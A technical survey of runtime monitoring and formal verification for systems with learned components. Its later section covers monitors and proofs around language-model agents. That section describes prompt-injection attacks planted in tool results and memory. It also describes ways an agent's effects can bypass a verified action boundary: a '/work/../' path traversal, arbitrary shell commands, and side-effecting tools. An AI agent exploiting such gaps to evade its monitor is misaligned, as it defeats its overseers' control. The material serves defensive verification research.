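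If the barrier is valid, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected score never grows. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha=5\%$, the alarm sounds at a score of 20. The test is called anytime-valid because this bound holds however often the monitor checks the score and whenever it stops. The bound applies to each run separately, so 100 runs with a valid barrier may produce up to five false alarms on average.

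This limits false alarms but not missed hazards. Suppose $R$ climbs steadily from 0.10 to 1, where the system becomes unsafe. Because of the cap on the stake, the score can grow at most tenfold, so it never reaches 20 and no alarm sounds. This follows because a valid barrier that starts at 0.10 allows a 10% chance of leaving the safe states, so one such exit is not strong enough evidence to reject the barrier at the 5% level.

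In simulations with two valid barriers and $\alpha=5\%$, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. With two invalid barriers, the alarm rate exceeded 5% from about four fifths of the starting states. For one of the invalid barriers, alarms sounded in 47% of runs although the system never became unsafe. These alarms correctly indicated that the barrier was invalid, but a driver would have considered them false alarms.

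Cao and colleagues also monitored a robot arm controlled by a large vision-language-action network, which turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted how often the arm left its permitted workspace in 180 faulty runs. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The alarm threshold could stay constant, or it could start lower or higher and approach the same final value.

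| Threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 |
| Lower at first | 27% | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| Higher at first | 10% | 65 |

Accepting more false alarms reduced the number of missed hazards. No theorem determines the numbers in the last column. Many of the remaining failures happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. The arm completed its tasks in only about 6% of faulty runs, with or without the stop. The method needs the actual state to evaluate the barrier, and Cao and colleagues leave partially observed systems to future work.

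### Estimating risk with a learned Markov model

A hidden Markov model represents a state that the monitor cannot observe. It specifies the possible states, the probability of moving from each state to another, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A monitor can use the model and the readings so far to calculate the probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps, but the model's probabilities are difficult to get right.

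In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn an interval for each probability from simulated runs in which the true state is known. In operation, the monitor receives only the readings and reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals would give. Suppose the probability that a vehicle is on the runway is between 10% and 30%. A sensor reports "clear" in 90% of cases when the runway is clear and in 20% when it is not. After a "clear" report, the probability that the vehicle is there lies between 2.4% and 8.7%, and the monitor uses 8.7%.

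If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, this monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that uses the exact probabilities. Even the ideal monitor can miss hazards when the readings look harmless. Skurka and colleagues also show that the intervals converge on the true probabilities as the number of runs grows without limit, provided the model contains the right states. An engineer cannot infer from this convergence how likely the intervals are to contain the true probabilities after a particular number of runs.

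The experiments compared monitors on simulated aircraft landings, two robots avoiding each other, and a board game. In one of the robot tests, a model that used a single estimate for each probability understated the risk in almost half the cases, whereas the interval model almost always overstated it. In the main comparison, the interval monitor missed no more hazards than the ideal one, except in a version of the board game where the researchers withheld part of the state. Its estimates took about 20 milliseconds for a model with 2,161 states, but learning did not finish within twelve hours for an airport model with 21,520 states.

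### Using these guarantees in a refinement proof

When the estimation error has a known bound, the developer keeps the true distance $d$ in the model, adds the estimate $\hat d$ as a new variable in the refinement, and relates the two with the invariant $|d-\hat d|\le 2$. The refined event tests only estimates, and the margins added to its guard make guard strengthening provable.

The repaired pool heater does not satisfy guard strengthening. It heats the water when the true temperature is 32 degrees and the sensor reads 29, although the original "heat" event requires a temperature below 30. For the first of their two repair methods, Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues instead prove that every sequence of true temperatures the repaired system produces is one the original could have produced through some event. This is enough to preserve the original safety invariant. Their second method permits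 actions that the original controller would not have taken in the same state, so its safety has to be proved separately.

A conformal bound cannot be an invariant, because it is false in some runs and one false step breaks the induction. If the developer writes it as an axiom, the proof will succeed and the failure rate will disappear from view. A better way is to state an assumption $A$, "every lower bound in this run is correct", and prove by refinement that the system is safe whenever $A$ holds. Whole-run calibration then supplies the missing probability:

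$$A\Rightarrow \mathit{safe} \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(A)\ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{together give}\quad \Pr(\mathit{safe})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The random-moment guarantee is too weak here. Each Waymo scene has 88 time steps, so a bound that is correct at 90% of random moments could still fail at least once in every scene.

The probability also depends on the controller, while a worst-case sensor bound does not have to. A retrained controller may drive the car into situations that are missing from the calibration runs. The monitor may do the same, because handing over to the fallback controller changes what the car does afterwards. Engineers who rely on a conformal bound therefore cannot replace the learned controller as freely as the Simplex architecture normally allows. They have to recalibrate after each replacement, with the monitor and fallback controller switched on.

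A limit on false alarms can support a claim about availability, such as "an unnecessary alarm interrupts at most 5% of runs", but not a safety invariant. Even an unreliable alarm can be added safely if it only restricts the learned controller. The train in the previous section may brake at any time, so requiring it to brake after an alarm only removes options, and the safety proof still holds however many hazards the alarm misses. But if the absence of an alarm permitted acceleration that the old guard forbade, the guard would be weaker and the proof would no longer apply.

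## Why learned components resist clean decomposition

An engineer who fits a better brake to the car in the earlier examples only has to test that it still slows the car by at least 2 metres per second squared. The rest of the safety proof still holds. Replacing a learned component is rarely this simple. For example, a conformal bound must be recalibrated whenever the network changes, even if the new network makes fewer mistakes.

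To divide a system into parts that can be checked separately, engineers must give each part a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. They must be able to prove that each part meets its contract without examining the other parts, and to replace a part with any other that meets the same contract. The brake's contract might assume a dry road and guarantee a deceleration of at least 2. A brake that achieves 3 on wet and dry roads can replace the original because it assumes less and guarantees more.

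Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest rule for combining separate proofs. Let $\langle A, M, P\rangle$ mean that any system which contains $M$ and satisfies $A$ also satisfies $P$. Then

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P\rangle \qquad \langle \mathit{true}, M_2, A\rangle}{\langle \mathit{true},\; M_1 \,\|\, M_2,\; P\rangle},$$

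where $M_1\,\|\,M_2$ is the two parts running together. If $M_1$ is the car with its controller and $M_2$ is a distance sensor, $A$ could be "every reading is within 2 metres of the truth". One team proves that the car stops in time if $A$ holds, another proves that the sensor satisfies $A$, and neither needs the other's design.

In the Simplex architecture, the learned controller's contract only requires its commands to stay within the car's physical limits, so one network can replace another without a new safety proof. Decomposition becomes difficult when the system relies on a network for tasks such as measuring distance or reaching the destination.

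### Examples in place of a contract

The only specification for a traffic-sign recogniser is a set of examples, and two networks can answer every example correctly but differ on other images. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Suppose a second network, trained on the same photographs, relied on the shape of the head instead. Both could classify every one of those photographs correctly, but the first would fail on a dog in the snow. Matching the examples therefore does not justify replacing one network with the other.

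The National Academies recommend that designers specify how many examples each scenario needs, how much the examples must vary, and what accuracy the network must reach. Several teams can write these requirements independently and compare them. Testing against the requirements gives an error rate for each scenario, but the proof rule needs a statement that is true of every input. The error rate is also reliable only if the test data vary in all the ways that matter, which nobody can confirm before the system is in use.

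### Neurons without tasks

A programmer who divides a program into procedures gives each one a task, such as finding the smallest item in a list, but training does not assign tasks to neurons. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, model each neuron as a separate process that exchanges values with its neighbours. Their model describes the inside of the network exactly, but the only specification they can compare it with is for the network's final output.

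A neuron has no contract of its own, as a small example shows. Network A computes $|x|$ by adding the outputs of two neurons, $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$. Network B computes the same function with the neurons $\max(0,2x)$ and $\max(0,-2x)$, and its last layer halves their sum. But if B's first neuron replaces A's, network A outputs 6 instead of 3 for $x=3$. The meaning of a neuron's value depends on the weights in the next layer, so a contract for the neuron would have to describe that layer too.

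Researchers can prove some facts about the inside of a network. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which presents the Marabou program for verifying networks, cites a finding that certain patterns of active neurons in a network always go with the same answer. Another team later proved this property with Marabou. But the proof applies to one set of weights, and retraining could change which patterns matter.

Engineers can still divide a system at a higher level. A typical self-driving system in the National Academies' report has eight vision components, and people can inspect what passes between them. But each component is a network without a full specification, and changes to one can affect the others.

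### Changes that spread

In 2015, Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up this problem as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a network has learned to estimate a distance by averaging the readings of two equally good sensors. A supplier then changes the second sensor, doubling its errors. After retraining, the best weights are 0.8 for the first sensor and 0.2 for the second, so the estimate now depends much more on the first sensor, even though only the second changed.

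Correcting a mistake in one component can also cause harm. Suppose a recogniser reports every distance 2 metres too short, and a planning network trained on its reports has learned to add 2 metres. If another team corrects the recogniser, the planner still adds 2 metres and so overestimates every distance. Both networks work as their teams intended, but the car may stop past the mark.

In a robot-grasping example from the National Academies, the success rate fell drastically when the shape of the gripper changed, although the gripper is a mechanical part outside the network. Schuler warns in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components* that a new model can produce data in the same format as the old one and still make different errors. A programmer who checks only that the types match will not notice the change in errors.

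### A more accurate recogniser in a less safe system

In this simplified example, an aircraft on a taxiway is either at the centre or at the edge, and a network reads its position from a camera image. At the centre, a wrong reading sends the aircraft to the edge. At the edge, a correct reading brings it back to the centre, and a wrong one takes it off the taxiway, after which the crew return it to the centre. The old network misreads 10% of images at the centre and 0.1% at the edge. The new network misreads 1% at the centre and 5% at the edge.

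| For every 100,000 readings at the centre | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings at the centre | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Readings at the edge | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong readings at the edge | 10 | 50 |
| Share of all readings that are correct | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| Times the aircraft leaves the taxiway | 10 | 50 |

The new network makes about a tenth as many mistakes, but the aircraft leaves the taxiway five times as often. Training can easily produce such a network. The National Academies explain that statistical learning tends to lower the overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases in order to do better on common ones.

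Giving each position its own accuracy target would help, but the targets would depend on each other. The new network matches the old one's safety if it is wrong in at most 1% of readings at the edge. If it were wrong twice as often at the centre, the aircraft would reach the edge twice as often, so the limit there would have to be 0.5%. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that a foundation model's good benchmark results do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly.

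### Interventions that change the inputs

Adding a monitor changes which images the network receives. Suppose the aircraft has a separate, accurate position sensor, and a fallback controller takes over at the edge and slowly brings the aircraft back. The network then takes five readings on each visit to the edge instead of one. Edge readings rise from 1% to 4.8% of the total, and the network's overall accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.8%, although its weights are unchanged. The aircraft is safer because the network does not steer at the edge, but an accuracy figure measured without the monitor no longer applies.

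The fallback controller may also return control in situations missing from the training data, for example when the aircraft is stationary at an odd angle. In the highway experiments by Prebet and colleagues, a network that never crashed in its test runs often crashed when started from other states. The state in which a monitor hands back control is also a starting state for the network, so a test that ends at the first intervention does not show how the network behaves once it regains control.

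### Replacing a controller within a tolerance

A network can have an exact specification if it replaces a conventional controller. One reason to replace a controller with a network is to save memory. Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, cites an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which a network needed 1,000 times less storage than the original lookup table and ran faster, with comparable accuracy.

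Attala and colleagues work in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software with a formal meaning. Their example is a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to keep its balance. One of its controllers receives the error $e$ in the vehicle's angle and the change $d$ in that error, and outputs

$$f(e,d)=Pe+Dd,$$

where $P$ and $D$ are constants. They replace this controller with a network that has two inputs, one hidden layer and one output. Since an exact match is unrealistic, they relax refinement. A network $R$ conforms to a controller $Q$ within $\varepsilon$ if $R$ would refine $Q$ once each of $Q$'s output values is allowed to move by up to $\varepsilon$. The inputs and the order of events must still match exactly. They also prove that

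$$P_0\sqsubseteq Q \ \text{ and }\ R \text{ conforms to } Q \text{ within } \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; R \text{ conforms to } P_0 \text{ within } \varepsilon.$$

A developer can therefore refine an abstract specification $P_0$ into a precise controller in the ordinary way and introduce the network last.

The proof uses Isabelle, a general proof assistant, for the argument about events and refinement, and Marabou for the remaining numerical question of whether any input makes the network's output $N(e,d)$ differ from $f(e,d)$ by $\varepsilon$ or more. The developer first divides each input's range into intervals. For every pair of intervals, Marabou searches for an output at least $\varepsilon$ below the smallest value of $f$ there, or at least $\varepsilon$ above the largest. If it finds one, the developer can use the input that produced it to retrain the network.

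The intervals have to be narrow. When $P=1.5$, $D=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.05$, and $e$ and $d$ both lie between 0 and 0.1, $f$ ranges from 0 to 0.2, so the test accepts any output between −0.05 and 0.25. At $e=d=0$ the correct output is 0, but a network that returned 0.24 would pass. The test therefore limits the error only to $\varepsilon$ plus the variation of $f$ within the region, which is 0.25 here. Intervals of width 0.01 reduce the limit to 0.07, but if both inputs range from −1 to 1, the number of regions rises from 400 to 40,000.

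Attala and colleagues use the method to transfer a property of the original software to the version with the network. With $D$ set to zero, the original software sets both motor speeds to $P$ times the measured angle. The version with the network does the same within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The paper does not report a numerical value for $\varepsilon$, so the example shows how the method works more than how good the network is.

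The proof concerns the commands the software sends. Showing that the Segway stays upright would take another argument, because small errors can add up once the output affects the next input. If a network's speed command for a car is always 0.1 metres per second too high, after a minute the car is 6 metres ahead of where it should be. An engineer could treat $\varepsilon$ as another disturbance in the model of the plant and prove that the system tolerates it.

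Conformance also lacks some properties that make refinement useful for stepwise development. If one network is within 0.1 of a second, and the second is within 0.1 of a controller, the first may be 0.2 from the controller. Attala notes that conformance is therefore not transitive and that, in general, conforming parts do not guarantee a conforming whole. The method covers only controllers that read all their inputs, produce their outputs, and keep no memory between cycles. It does not cover perception, where no conventional controller exists to supply the function $f$.

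### Deriving what perception must get right

Păsăreanu and colleagues derive a contract for the perception component from the rest of the system. Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

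1. They model the controller and the aircraft with a finite number of positions and headings, and allow the network's estimate to be anything at all.
2. They mark the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
3. Working backwards, they find every estimate after which nothing the network reports could prevent such a state.
4. They forbid those estimates. The sequences of estimates that remain form the assumption.

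The result is the weakest possible assumption, meaning that a perception system keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies the assumption. The assumption serves as a contract, so engineers can swap in any perception system that satisfies it without having to define what a taxiway looks like in pixels.

It also shows which mistakes matter. In the coarsest model, distance and heading each have three possible values, so there are nine possible estimates. When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, none of the nine can cause an immediate violation. When it is far to the right and pointing further right, only a left turn is safe, and three of the nine estimates produce one. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images. If errors in distance and heading are independent, as their model assumes, these rates imply that the estimate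 in this second state is right in only 31% of cases but leads to the safe command in 74%. An accuracy test would count the other 43% as failures even though the command is safe. The researchers' industrial partner uses the derived conditions to help write requirements for the network.

The calculation doesn't analyze the network, so the network's 24 layers add no computation. The assumption had 7 states for the coarsest model and 301 for the finest. The finest model allowed 303 different estimates, and its calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. The proof rule still requires someone to show that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this infeasible and propose using the assumption as a monitor instead.

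At run time the monitor receives the estimates but not the true position. It can still guarantee safety because each command in the model has exactly one result, so the monitor can track the aircraft from its known starting point using only the commands. The guarantee would not hold if there were a crosswind that the model leaves out. The monitor also aborts the run at the first forbidden estimate. In the analysis, the probability of an abort approached 1 as runs became longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

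Later work replaces the missing proof about the network with statistics. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses data to put confidence intervals on how often each perception error occurs, then calculates the system's risk over every model within those intervals. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) needs only a bound on the perception error, which it obtains by conformal calibration. Păsăreanu (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measures a network separately under each environmental condition and bounds the system's error probability however the conditions alternate. All these guarantees depend on data that represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

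### Contracts at the seam

Schuler's doctoral project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, described in a 2026 research plan, concentrates on the point where a network's output becomes a fact or command for ordinary software. A "seam contract" at this point has four elements:

- a description of the data that may cross, including confidence, time of measurement and the version of the model;
- a numbered version of the rules for using the data, such as how old a reading may be;
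- a monitor that checks each item against the rules and triggers a fallback if one fails;
- a record of the rules checked, the evidence and the outcome.

Suppose a vision network reports a pedestrian 20 metres ahead with 90% confidence. The monitor can easily check that the reading is less than a tenth of a second old, but it cannot check from one report whether pedestrians are present in 90% of such cases. Schuler separates these two kinds of condition and assigns the second to statistical tests. Zheng and colleagues add that a component should be able to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the planner does not treat an unreliable estimate as fact.

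The record of versions and dependencies should also show which parts need retesting after a change. In the taxiway example, the old and new networks produce the same kind of data, so the seam contract would reveal the danger only if it included their error rates at the edge. Schuler accepts that a change hidden behind an unchanged format may require broader tests. He plans to try the idea on a simulated perception system and a language-model assistant, and to count the faults that limited retesting misses. The tool and the experiments are still to come, so there is no evidence yet that seam contracts reduce the work.

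### What verifiers can handle

A verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs stay within limits for every input in a region. The small network for $|x|$ illustrates the usual method. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper limit of 2 is valid but imprecise, because the two neurons are never active together. If the verifier splits the region at zero, one neuron is inactive in each half, and the upper limit falls to the correct value of 1. Larger networks may need a split for many neurons, and each split can double the number of cases. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient on every instance.

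Two competitions show the scale of the problems researchers now attempt. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on networks in isolation. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bound calculation with splitting. Sasaki and colleagues describe the other competition, which tests networks that control a moving system.

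| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (Sasaki and colleagues) | Five layers of 20 neurons | The car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows |
| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator (Kaulen and colleagues) | 203,000 parameters, 4 inputs | The output stays close to a simple linear formula |
| Two small vision transformers (Kaulen and colleagues) | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | The answer stays the same if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
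| VGGNet16 image classifier (Kaulen and colleagues) | 138 million parameters | The answer stays the same if between one and 150,528 pixel values change slightly |

The size of the largest network is a misleading measure of progress, because a competition entry is a problem to attempt and may not have been solved. Some versions of this one also change only a single pixel value. The two transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have only two or three layers. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify, and both classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. None of the table's properties for image classifiers specifies what a picture shows, so a stable wrong answer would satisfy them.

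Networks that control a moving system are harder to verify, because any imprecision in one cycle enlarges the set of states the verifier must consider in the next. In the cruise-control problem, the controlled car's starting speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. Four tools took part in 2026, on the same 12 problems as the year before. Sasaki and colleagues report that, despite a decade of progress, obstacles still rule out verifying very large networks.

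When a controller uses images, researchers can put a second network in front of it to generate an image from the aircraft's position and a few numbers that represent lighting and other conditions. The verifier then works with a handful of inputs instead of thousands of pixels. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) extends this approach to whole runs. Its method first searches for a run that fails, then calculates limits on the possible images, commands and next states. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to foggy days if the generator never produces fog.

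### Proving the surroundings or opening the network

Zheng and colleagues prefer to leave the foundation model unproved and place the trusted parts around it. The same approach treats a language model as an arbitrary source of actions, and it works for networks of any size. However, the proof does not show that the network is useful, since the safety theorem holds even if the fallback controller is in control the whole time. The monitor must also handle the worst command the network could send, and it needs information about the world that does not depend on the network.

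Attala and colleagues instead treat the network as a component "whose reliability can and should be established". A proof about the network can preserve the original controller's quality as well as its safety. But the engineers need to obtain a specification, use a network small enough to verify, and repeat the proof whenever they retrain it.

In the stopping-car example, a proof about the network's internals might let the network keep control for longer. At 10 metres per second, the switch takes control when fewer than 73 metres remain, because the network might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for two cycles. If a verifier proved that the network never commands more than 1 metre per second squared, and the car never accelerated faster than commanded, the limit would fall to 58 metres. But a line of code that caps the command at 1 would lower the limit equally and would still work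 after retraining. The proof's only advantage is that it shows the cap would never have to change a command.

For safety, proving properties of the system around the network seems the better default wherever a monitor can check or limit the network's output. Proofs about the network itself are most practical for small controllers, which are also the easiest to monitor. They would be most valuable for perception, because a monitor often cannot independently tell whether an image contains a pedestrian. But perception networks are large, and there is no full specification to prove they meet. Engineers who depend on one therefore need a second sensor that fails in different ways, error rates measured in the conditions of use, or a task in which the likely mistakes are harmless.

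## Monitors around language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a loop. A program called an agent framework gives a language model a task, carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get the next action. An action might read a file, call a software tool or make a payment. The language model is the learned controller, and the plant is the files, accounts and online services that its actions affect. If every effect on the outside world must pass through one interface in the framework, that interface is the action boundary, and a monitor there can check each action before it takes effect.

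Monitoring a language-model agent is in some ways easier than monitoring a car. If the monitor blocks a payment, the payment doesn't happen, whereas a car keeps moving whatever the switch does. The monitor also receives the amount and recipient as exact values, not as estimates from a camera. The hard parts are deciding which actions are harmful and making sure no effect bypasses the boundary.

### A proof that covers any language model

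*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a small agent framework safe without assuming anything about the language model inside it. The proof uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represents the language model as a procedure with a return type, "action", and no body. The verifier must therefore allow for any value of that type at every step, which verification researchers call "havoc". The stopping-car proof also left its learned controller's choices open, but within the car's physical limits. Here the type is the only limit, so the model's output must be an action, but it can be any action, including a request to read any file.

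A language model produces text, which a parser turns into a typed action. A parsing error may cause the task to fail, but it cannot cause a policy violation, because the framework checks every action the parser outputs.

The proof relates two models of the framework. The abstract model $M$ describes which effects may occur, and the concrete model $I$ describes the framework's loop. In both, a step starts in a state $s$, receives an action $a$, emits a boundary event $e$ and ends in a state $s'$. The boundary event represents the effect on the outside world, such as opening a file. A policy $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ determines whether the step is acceptable. The concrete model refines the abstract one if there are a relation $\mathcal R$ between their states and a relation $\mathcal Q$ between their events that meet three conditions:

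1. The initial states match: $(s_M^0,s_I^0)\in\mathcal R$.
2. For every matching pair of states and every concrete step $s_I\xrightarrow[a]{e_I}s_I'$, the abstract model has a step $s_M\xrightarrow[a]{e_M}s_M'$ with the same action, such that $(s_M',s_I')\in\mathcal R$ and $(e_M,e_I)\in\mathcal Q$.
3. In every such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies the abstract model's policy, $\Pi_M$, then the concrete step satisfies the concrete model's policy, $\Pi_I$.

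Condition 2 is the simulation obligation from Event-B with the boundary events added, and $\mathcal R$ does the job of the gluing invariant.

Suppose the policy permits reads only inside the folder `/work/`, and the language model outputs a request to read `/work/notes.txt`. In the concrete model, the path passes the framework's test, so the framework emits a "read" event and adds the path to its list of files read. The abstract model can take the same action, emitting a matching event and adding the path to its own list. The abstract step satisfies the policy because the path is inside the folder, so by condition 3 the concrete step also satisfies it.

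Now the language model outputs a request for `/home/ann/tax.pdf`. The path fails the test, so the framework does not open the file and emits a "no-effect" event, which the abstract model matches with its own. Neither list changes, so the states still match, and the policy holds because no file was read.

If the framework opened the file before checking the path, the concrete step would emit a "read" event for the tax file. No step in the abstract model emits a matching event, so condition 2 would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

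The soundness theorem also assumes that every step of the abstract model satisfies $\Pi_M$ whatever actions it receives. For any run of the framework with any language model, condition 1 matches the initial states, and condition 2 then gives a matching abstract step for each concrete step in turn. These abstract steps form a run with exactly the same actions. Every step of that run satisfies $\Pi_M$ by assumption, so every concrete step satisfies $\Pi_I$ by condition 3. The proof holds for any sequence of actions, so it still applies if a more capable language model chooses different ones.

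### The PocketFlow experiment

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a minimal framework in which a developer defines an agent's workflow as a graph of stages. Their version has four types of action. Its policy permits reads only inside a workspace folder, calls only to listed tools, and further steps only until the loop reaches a fixed limit.

Language models wrote the specification, the concrete model and the refinement proof. Dafny checks the proof and would catch a mistake there, but it does not check whether the specification is the right one. A language model that sees the code might state what the code already does as the requirement. The researchers therefore had the model write the safety property from a description of the interface and a fixed template, without access to the code. For comparison, they also ran the process with the code visible to the model.

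Each draft had to pass three checks before the final proof attempt. It had to be valid Dafny, the proof had to fail after the software removed almost all of the draft's invariant, and the proof had to fail again after a language model introduced a plausible error.

There were two workflows and four runs. Every path through the workflows passed the checks, and Dafny proved every final obligation, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens than runs with it, because the model also had to read the code.

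One of the specifications nevertheless missed an important requirement. The second workflow answers questions by reading documents, and it should read only those on an approved list. The template had no field for documents. Its closest match was a list of tool calls, with the condition that every recorded call use an approved tool.

With the barrier, the language model treated each document read as a tool call, so the condition restricted which documents the agent could read. Without the barrier, the model read the code, which made no tool calls in this workflow, and left the list empty at every step. This made the condition vacuously true, like the stop-line rule with its distances in the wrong unit, and nothing restricted which documents the agent could read.

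Both versions passed all three checks, which damaged the part of the proof that relates the two models and confirmed that the proof then failed. None of the checks tested whether each safety condition ever applied to anything. Moon and Varshney propose adding that test, which here would require a reachable state with at least one recorded tool call. Until someone adds it, a reviewer has to compare the template with each new workflow by hand. The reviewer also has to read the version with the barrier carefully, because "tool" means "document" there.

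### Runtime rules and proved policy code

Two earlier systems formally verify less of the agent. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives users a small language for writing rules that the software checks while the agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. The other possible responses are to stop the task, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. Nobody proves that the rules, or the code that decides who counts as family, are correct.

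They tested hand-written rules in three domains:

- **Code.** The researchers gave an agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333. In two of the 25 categories, the programs turned out not to contain the intended flaw, and without those categories the rules flagged 91%. On inspection, the researchers let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless.
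- **Household robots.** On 250 risk cases, the agent carried out no hazardous instructions with the rules switched on. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- **Driving.** In eight scenarios where the vehicle had broken traffic law or become stuck, the rules prevented the failure every time.

Evaluating the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did worse, catching 87% of the risky code and preventing five of the eight driving failures. One of its household rules banned all pouring, which protects laptops but also stops the robot from watering a plant.

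In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a request in English into a Python policy function and a set of conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. The system tests the function, and a verifier called Nagini then tries to prove that it meets the conditions. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

While the agent is running, another call to a language model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's text. In an example from this step's instructions, the agent is to email one person by address and another by name only, and the model supplies an address for the second person that is not in the text. A policy function may be proved to reject every address outside the company and still approve an email to the wrong person, because it checks the address the model supplied. Miculicich and colleagues accept that a person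 must also check the conditions, since a language model wrote them.

VeriGuard's main test, Agent Security Bench, contains attacks that plant malicious instructions in places such as the user's request, the results of tools and the agent's memory. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 50% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the language model. VeriGuard reduced this to zero for all four models. So did a simpler defence that used a language model to check whether each action complied with the policy, but agents protected by VeriGuard completed 12 to 23 percentage points more of their original tasks. On a test of access to hospital databases, VeriGuard made no mistakes.

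These results provide little evidence about the value of the proof itself. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, attacks stopped succeeding before they added formal verification. A proof is useful mainly for inputs that no test covers, and a benchmark cannot measure that benefit directly.

VeriGuard proves facts about the function that makes a decision, while the PocketFlow work proves facts about the framework that calls it. A designer could use both. If the framework offers two ways to send an email but calls the function for only one, the proof about the function still holds, even though emails sent the other way go unchecked. Trying to prove that the framework always calls the function would expose this gap, provided that the model of the framework includes both ways.

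### What has to pass through the boundary

Moon and Varshney state as their main assumption that the theorem covers only effects the concrete model represents as events. The guarantee excludes any effect the agent can cause by another route. For example, an approved tool that formats reports could also download images from web addresses in the text. The framework would record a permitted tool call, while the tool sent a request to a server not named in the policy. Faults in the operating system are another route. Moon and Varshney recommend running the agent in a sandbox, which restricts what its software can reach, to limit the damage from effects the proof does not cover.

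The concrete model is also an abstraction, and it leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware. Dafny compiles the verified program to Python. The researchers tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

The policy can also be wrong. The PocketFlow proof uses the condition that a path begins with the name of the workspace folder. Read literally, this condition allows `/work/../home/ann/tax.pdf`, which begins with `/work/` even though the two dots lead back out of the folder. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the framework could satisfy the proved condition and still open the tax file.

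The guarantee is strongest when each type of action can do only a few things. A policy can describe all the effects of an action such as "read a file in the workspace". By contrast, a single shell command can delete files, start programs or contact a server. If the tool list includes "run this command", the theorem still holds because every recorded tool call is on the list, but the agent can do anything the shell can do. Moon and Varshney say that such an action "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive".

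Filtering commands by their text is a weak remedy. A filter may block the standard command for deleting files, but a harmless-looking command that runs a Python script can delete them too. Predicting the effects of an arbitrary script is much harder than checking a path.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, avoid the prediction by running the command first:

1. The system gives the command a disposable layer on top of the real files, so that any changes stay in that layer. A proxy holds back network requests.
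2. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into eleven types of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
3. A monitor checks these actions against the policy.
4. If the policy permits them all, the system applies the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The action boundary therefore moves from the command to its effects, which again have narrow types. The researchers wrote the monitor in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and proved, among other things, that adding a permissive rule can never override a required prohibition and that a refused action leaves the monitor's records unchanged.

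The translation from operating-system calls to abstract actions has no such proof. In refinement terms, this translation links the concrete and abstract models. Sistla and colleagues tested it on randomly generated sequences of file operations. They also have to trust the operating system, the recording software and the proxy.

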